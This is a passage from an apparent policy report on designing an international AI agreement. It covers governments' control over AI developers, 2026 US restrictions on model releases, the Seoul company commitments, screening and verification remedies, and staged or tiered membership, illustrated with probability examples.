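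If g is 0.8, d is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the probability of compliance is 0.56. A perfect test that screened out every government that meant to cheat would raise g to 1 and the probability of compliance to 0.70. Better control over developers, with c rising to 0.9 while g stayed at 0.8, would raise the probability more, to 0.76. Control matters most in a country with many developers, where d is likely to be low. If each of five companies would comply with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all five would comply is only 0.59.

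### Voluntary and involuntary defection

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table and with domestic groups at another. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks a promise because it gains from doing so, and involuntarily when it cannot keep a promise because ratification has failed at home. Putnam counted any domestic decision needed to carry out an agreement as part of its ratification. For example, if a government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund but labor unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification of an AI agreement would fail in the same way if a company ignored a limit on training.

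Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, turned Putnam's two-level game metaphor into a formal model and found that incomplete information about what domestic groups want is crucial to explaining involuntary defection. A government that knew which of its AI companies would resist a limit could settle with them before signing, or promise less.

Putnam also warned that a negotiator might present voluntary defection as involuntary. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan confessed to his nuclear sales on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. Khan had run a state laboratory, so the government should have had more control over him than over a private company. Outsiders still could not establish which officials had known about the sales.

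Members of an AI group would face the same doubt after a breach. Suppose they think a government is cooperative with probability 0.7, and they expect one of its companies to break the limit with probability 0.1 if the government is cooperative and 0.5 if it is exploitative. After a breach, the probability that the government is cooperative falls to 0.32. Either type would blame the company, so what the government does next is better evidence than its excuse. Suppose 90 percent of cooperative governments but only 30 percent of exploitative ones would shut down the project and admit inspectors. A government that did so would raise the probability to 0.58.

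Doubts about control can also affect whom states admit. Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection?*, consider how the membership of institutions such as the European Union changes when some states doubt others' capacity to meet their obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suggest admitting only states that will seldom have to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce stricter ones. This reason for restricting membership differs from M1, which is about group size, and M2, which is about motives, because a small, well-meaning state could still often have to break the rules.

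Downs and colleagues are skeptical, however, when governments say they lack the capacity to comply. Rich countries that broke fishing agreements could have monitored their own fleets, but they saw little reason to make their fishermen obey rules that other countries would probably ignore. A government that expected its rival's AI developers to carry on might be just as reluctant to restrain its own, so its control over them would depend partly on its willingness to use that control.

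### US control over model releases in 2026

The Trump administration finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for any joint testing program. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, and other members of an AI group would want similar access.

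The framework grew out of a June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

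Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law instead, ordering Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

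Anthropic disagreed but complied the day the letter arrived. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the security flaw behind the order appeared minor and that other public models could do the same things. On June 26 the department exempted selected partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

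OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without a public order. At the government's request, it first released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model became publicly available on July 9. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers, which made the system voluntary in name only. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI instead explained that it considered a limited release the best route to a broad one, but did not want this process to become the long-term default.

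These events are good evidence that the US government can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that it could enforce a limit on training. Export law concerns what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so a developer could train a forbidden system, let only American employees use it, and export nothing. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report test results, but no president has used that law to stop a training run.

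Even the government's power over releases is legally uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the June order "novel and uncertain", because a user who sends Fable a question never receives the underlying technology. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. If a court ruled against such an order while an AI agreement was in force, the United States could break the agreement involuntarily. A foreign government would then have to judge whether US officials had tried hard to win the case.

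American developers' aims can differ from their government's. Anthropic's chief executive called for the slowdown that Trump rejected in September, so an observer who looked only at the White House would have underestimated at least one leading company's willingness to accept restraint. It is easier for a company to call for general limits than to accept limits on its own product, and both Anthropic and OpenAI objected when the government restricted theirs. But Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so its objection does not show that it would resist an agreement that Congress had approved.

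### Chinese control over developers

The Chinese government has more formal ways to control its developers. It regulates AI services, and a 2017 law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies. The state can also buy influence, as it did in 2021 when a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

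Chinese companies nevertheless sometimes act against the government's wishes. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, regulators ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and in 2022 they fined the company about $1.2 billion. The government failed to prevent the listing but could punish Didi severely afterward.

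In AI, too, a developer's actions and aims can differ from the government's plans. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to use chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, whereas the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put more emphasis on spreading existing AI through industry and public services. These differences show that an observer cannot infer a Chinese developer's aims from an official plan, though they do not show that DeepSeek would defy a limit on training.

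The Chinese government's control over AI training is uncertain too. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover models that companies use only internally, and a secret training run is easier for regulators to miss than a share listing in New York. If Beijing said that a company had broken a limit without the government's knowledge, a foreign government would probably be skeptical because of China's reputation for control, though the claim might sometimes be true.

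The Chinese government and Chinese developers seem largely to agree on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released such models, which helps them win users abroad, and the government's AI Plus plan supports open-source development. The US framework does not cover open-weight models, and it could not compel Chinese companies to submit theirs even if it did. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an AI policy consultant as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

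### Three remedies

An AI group could admit companies alongside states, require each government to prove that it controls its developers, or screen the developers itself. The table gives judgments of how well each remedy would handle three ways private development could undermine an agreement.

| Remedy | Company moves abroad | Company publishes its weights | Government hides behind a company |
|---|---|---|---|
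| Admit companies | The promise moves with the company | Works only before publication | Weak, since a government can pressure a company |
| Require proof of legal control | Weak unless the law covers foreign operations | Works only before publication | Strong, since the excuse becomes harder to believe |
| Screen developers | Strong if members control the chips it needs | Works only before publication | Weak, since the state may have its own projects |

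### Admitting companies: the Seoul commitments

The closest precedent for company membership is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

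Three of the 20 signatories were Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu signed in Seoul, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement there. A company can therefore accept language on AI risk at a meeting where its government does not. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, so their absence from the Seoul list does not show that they rejected all such promises.

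By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so. Signatories have also disagreed with outsiders about what the commitments require. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information, while Google said it was honoring them. No institution had the authority to settle the dispute, and a company that broke its commitments would have lost little besides its reputation.

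A stricter version could make the benefits of membership, such as shared test results, depend on outside audits. This would help if a company moved to another country, because its own promise would still apply, but it would do little to restrain governments. Anthropic's experience in June shows that a government can override a developer's plans within a day. An exploitative government could use the same kind of power to force a company into a secret military project, whatever the company had promised.

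### Proof of legal control before entry

An agreement could require each government to show, before joining, that it has the legal power to find and stop forbidden training runs. At a minimum, its law would have to require developers to report large runs in advance and give officials the authority to halt them. Such a law would show that the government is able to comply with the agreement, but would not show that it intends to.

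Proof of control would also weaken the excuse that a company had acted alone. In the earlier example, a cooperative government had a 0.1 probability of a breach, and a breach lowered the probability that a government was cooperative from 0.7 to 0.32. If legal control cut the probability of a breach under a cooperative government to 0.02 and nothing else changed, a breach would lower the probability that the government was cooperative to about 0.09. A government that accepted this condition would therefore have more to lose by using a company to disguise its own breach.

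A drill would be better evidence than a statute that a government can halt private AI work. Members could choose a large data center, ask the government to halt work there for a day, and check whether the work stopped. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping a cluster of 29,000 chips for a day would cost about $1.4 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. The drill would not show whether the government knew about every large cluster in the country.

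The main objection to admitting only governments with tight control over AI developers is that this might favor those best able to hide a breach. Officials who can order any developer to stop may also be able to order one to continue in secret and keep its employees quiet. Independent companies, courts and whistleblowers make that harder. The group could reduce this risk by requiring each government to have a narrow power to stop training and to legally protect employees who report violations.

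The United States might fail such a test. The June order rested on broad executive discretion, as Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, so a president could drop it as quickly as he adopted it. Durable control over training would probably require an act of Congress. If the group insisted on one and Congress refused, it would exclude a leading AI state for a reason unrelated to its government's intentions. Members could instead admit the United States on the basis of a temporary order and withhold some benefits until Congress acted.

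A state's legal control over a company also weakens when the company leaves. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese law, but by then the company had moved. A frontier developer would find it harder to relocate because it needs far more computing power than Manus, which built its product on other companies' models.

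### Screening developers directly

Efforts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea offer a precedent for screening companies. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Port officials could check a ship's certificate and refuse entry or detain the ship if it had none. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite.

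An AI group could similarly certify developers and forbid companies in member states to sell chips or rent large clusters to any developer without a certificate. A developer that relocated would still need the certificate, just as a tanker needs one whatever flag it flies. This would help where the developer's home government was weak, because the group would not have to rely entirely on that government.

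Unlike a tanker, which has to enter ports where officials can inspect it, a developer with its own chips and data centers may need nothing further from other countries for years. Google designs its own AI chips, and Chinese developers can increasingly use domestic ones. Screening could also miss newcomers. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was little known outside the industry until its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. A government could also train a forbidden system in a military laboratory while its certified companies passed every inspection.

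### Models that nobody can recall

None of these remedies can undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, although export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because users reached it through Anthropic's service. If Anthropic had published the weights, users could have kept their copies.

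An agreement would therefore have to require testing before publication. The US government has been moving slowly toward this. In August 2026, officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A ban on publishing powerful models would be easier to enforce than a recall, but it would also stop outside researchers from studying them and leave countries that cannot train their own without access to them.

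Developers could also use published weights to get around a limit on training. Suppose members may not use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. One company uses 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> and publishes the weights. A second company, in another country, downloads them and adds 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The resulting model took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, yet each company stayed within the limit and each government can truthfully say so. Members could close this gap by counting the original model's operations toward the second company's total, as long as developers had to disclose which model they started from.

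## Small founding groups, tiers of membership and staged admission

An AI group has options between rejecting a government that cannot yet show it controls its AI developers and giving it full membership. The group can start with a few states and add others in sequence, give members different rights, or admit a state on trial. It may therefore start closed and later open, or be open but reserve its main decisions for a few members.

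### Starting with the most committed states

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group can reach deeper cooperation if it begins with its most committed members and admits others in order than if it starts large.

Gilligan's example of eleven states, adapted to AI, shows why the order in which states join might matter. Suppose the first state wants to cap training at 1 unit of compute, the second at 2, and so on up to 11. The group chooses its first cap by simple majority, but needs three-quarters of the votes to change it. If all eleven states found the group, they choose a cap of 6. If only the first five do, they choose 3. Once the other six have joined, eight members want a looser cap, but they need nine votes, so the cap stays at 3. A twelfth member that also wanted a looser cap would give them the ninth vote.

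This works only if the later members want to join enough to accept a cap they consider too strict, so the group must have benefits it can withhold from non-members. The founders must also make the rules hard to change. If a simple majority could change the cap, the cap would rise to 6 once all eleven states had joined, whatever the order.

The history of trade rules offers some support for starting small. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* considers whether an agreement becomes less effective as it gains members, using the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Both raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined. But the states with the most to gain from freer trade may have joined first, so growth in membership may not have caused the decline.

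An agreement can also work when it starts with many members. Gilligan points out that the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies. Those members had made a demanding commitment to keep their exchange rates fixed.

### How founders can lose control of a group

Founders may misjudge the states they admit. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin (2017), in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, simulated groups of 4 to 30 founders. Each founder had a position from 1 to 100, which could represent how strict a rule it wanted. In each of 150 rounds, the members voted on one applicant. They could not see its true position, and their estimates had larger errors the further that position was from their own. Each member voted yes if it thought the applicant would shift the group's decisions toward the member's own position.

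If members made no errors, they would never admit anyone. Only members on the looser side of the median would vote for an applicant that wanted looser rules, while the median member and everyone on the stricter side would vote no. In this model, uncertainty about preferences therefore lets new members in, whereas M2 predicts that it keeps them out.

The median position moved most in groups that started small and had founders in separate clusters. New members then voted for applicants like themselves. Gray and colleagues give the example of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that four countries founded in 1991 to promote open markets. It later agreed to admit Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, whose goals were quite different. A former Brazilian foreign minister said the members had wrongly thought they could influence him.

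The members in these simulations cannot investigate an applicant further, set conditions or admit it on trial, and they care only about the balance of votes. Members of an AI agreement could do all three, and might want to admit a rival because of the systems it could build. The simulations therefore show that careless admission is dangerous, but they do not test the careful sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend.

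### An allied core that widens

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, proposes that nine allied countries found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would then invite others, including China, to buy shares and join. Members would need the project's approval to train any system with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

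A non-member country would be in good standing if it verifiably respected the same threshold and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. At first, good standing would be weak evidence of restraint, because a rival might work at or near the frontier and still keep its benefits. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold.

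Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies that bought shares could not vote. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty text omits that condition.

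Refusing a willing applicant would count as a major decision. Under the founders' condition, China could therefore join unless at least six of the nine founders objected. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, a single member can keep an applicant out.

The plan draws on Intelsat, the subject of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. In the early 1960s the US government committed to leading a global satellite communications system, partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Intelsat began in 1964 on interim terms, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced US control. Many countries joined, but the Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An allied AI project could likewise attract most countries but not its main rival.

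### A core of the two main rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Any country could join, but only two rivals, the United States and China, would initially sit on the executive council. Both would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical body.

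Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, the two countries would have to join first, and the rest of the world would have to join not long after. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

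Later members would accept the same limits as the founders. They would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) in a declared facility open to inspectors. In return they could buy AI chips, and the council might invite some of them to its debates without giving them a vote. Outsiders could rarely buy chips, though they might rent monitored ones. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

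### A summit with two tracks

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a looser arrangement, with two tracks, for the summits that began at Bletchley Park. One track would deal with the governance of advanced AI and admit countries on criteria that members reviewed periodically. The other would discuss how AI could serve the public interest and invite a wider set of countries.

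The criteria for the smaller track could include AI capability, expert talent, legal authority over leading developers, and existing or planned regulation. Velasco and colleagues list the European Union and 15 countries as likely members, including the United States and China but none in Africa or Latin America. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. Because the criteria are broad, members could use them to justify admitting or refusing many other countries, much as Davis found in other organizations.

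The smaller track would choose the summit's hosts and set its own agenda, while each host would set the agenda for the wider track. Neither track would make binding rules.

| | Allied core | US–China core | Two-track summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters first | The United States and eight partners | The United States and China | Probably 15 countries and the EU |
| What later joiners must do | Buy shares and accept the training threshold | Accept limits, declare chips and admit inspectors | Meet the criteria for the smaller track |
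| What outsiders receive | Profits, models and trade if in good standing | Few or no chips, some rented computing power | A place in the wider track, if invited |
| Who can block major decisions | The United States, or any four founders | The United States or China | Any state can refuse to sign a declaration |

### When the least trusted state matters most

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sequence is hardest to apply when the least trusted state is also one of the most important. If an allied group admits its rival last, the largest outside risk goes uncovered the longest, but admitting the rival first lets it help write the rules.

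Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's developers have a 5 percent chance of causing a global disaster in each year the rival is outside the agreement and a 2 percent chance in each year it is inside. If the rival never joins, the chance of a disaster over ten years is 40 percent. If an allied core admits the rival after five years, the chance is 30 percent. If the core includes both rivals but takes two years to negotiate, the chance is 23 percent.

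But the rival might use its early influence to weaken the rules. If this raised the annual risk inside the agreement from 2 to 4 percent, the ten-year risk with the rival in the founding group would be 35 percent, higher than if the rival were admitted to a stricter agreement after five years. The two approaches are equally safe when the annual risk under the weaker rules is about 3.1 percent. The choice therefore depends on how much the rival would weaken the rules and whether it would ever join an agreement that others had written.

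The harm a veto does depends on what happens when members disagree. Under the superintelligence draft, a training run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A veto by either side stops the run, which makes the agreement stricter. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a site where a member suspects a violation, also needs the consent of both governments, so either could block an inspection to protect a secret site of its own.

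Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns. They modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a safer default, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI council with two members could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both objected.

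The two-track summit avoids the dilemma by requiring less of its members. The United States and China could both join at the start because membership would give neither country power over binding rules, but it also would not require them to limit their AI development. Those limits would still be needed, and could be negotiated at the summit.

### Provisional entry and growing rights

The waiver that gave India access to nuclear trade but no vote is one form of partial membership. An AI group could go further and expand a new member's rights as inspectors continued to find no violations. Suppose members initially put the probability that the entrant is cooperative at 0.4. They expect inspectors to find no violation in a given year with probability 0.95 if it is cooperative and 0.6 if it is exploitative. One year without a violation raises the probability that it is cooperative to 0.51, three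 to 0.73 and five to 0.87. The group might share test results after one year, sell the entrant advanced chips after three and give it a vote after five.

An exploitative state could comply until it had the right it wanted, so the group should be most careful with benefits that a state would keep after leaving. Under the superintelligence draft, for example, members could normally buy chips freely, since chips last only a few years. But each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, because a state might join, build its own chip factories and then withdraw.

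Staged entry may also be easier to defend to voters. Croatia joined the European Union in 2013 and, ten years later, adopted the euro and entered the Schengen area, which has largely abolished internal border checks. Ferry, Lim and colleagues (*Making the Club Stronger*, 2026) ran survey experiments in Italy, Germany and Switzerland and found that telling people about these later steps could improve their views of both the EU and Croatia. But Croatia was already a partner, so the result may not apply to a rival.

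China and the United States would each probably object to a trial period that the other did not have to serve. They could instead start with modest obligations and take on stricter ones together. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures before imposing the full limits. They also consider having countries declare their largest data centers first and smaller ones later, but warn that this would give states more time to hide chips. Each step would need both governments' agreement, so the process could stall while the rules were still weak.

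### Suspension

Mercosur suspended Venezuela in December 2016, four years after it joined, for failing to adopt the bloc's rules. The four founders could do this without Venezuela's consent. Suspending a leading AI state would be harder under either of the two more ambitious designs. The council in the superintelligence draft could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. In Forethought's project, the United States would have enough votes to defeat any measure against it.

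Barring the accused state from voting would not work in a council of two, because its rival would then be the only judge. A larger council or an independent panel could make the decision instead.

Suspension would also do less damage if it removed a state's rights but not its obligations. The state would lose its vote, its access to shared test results and its right to buy chips, while inspectors stayed in its data centers and the limit on training still applied. It could order the inspectors to leave, but the other members would then know that it no longer accepted inspection.
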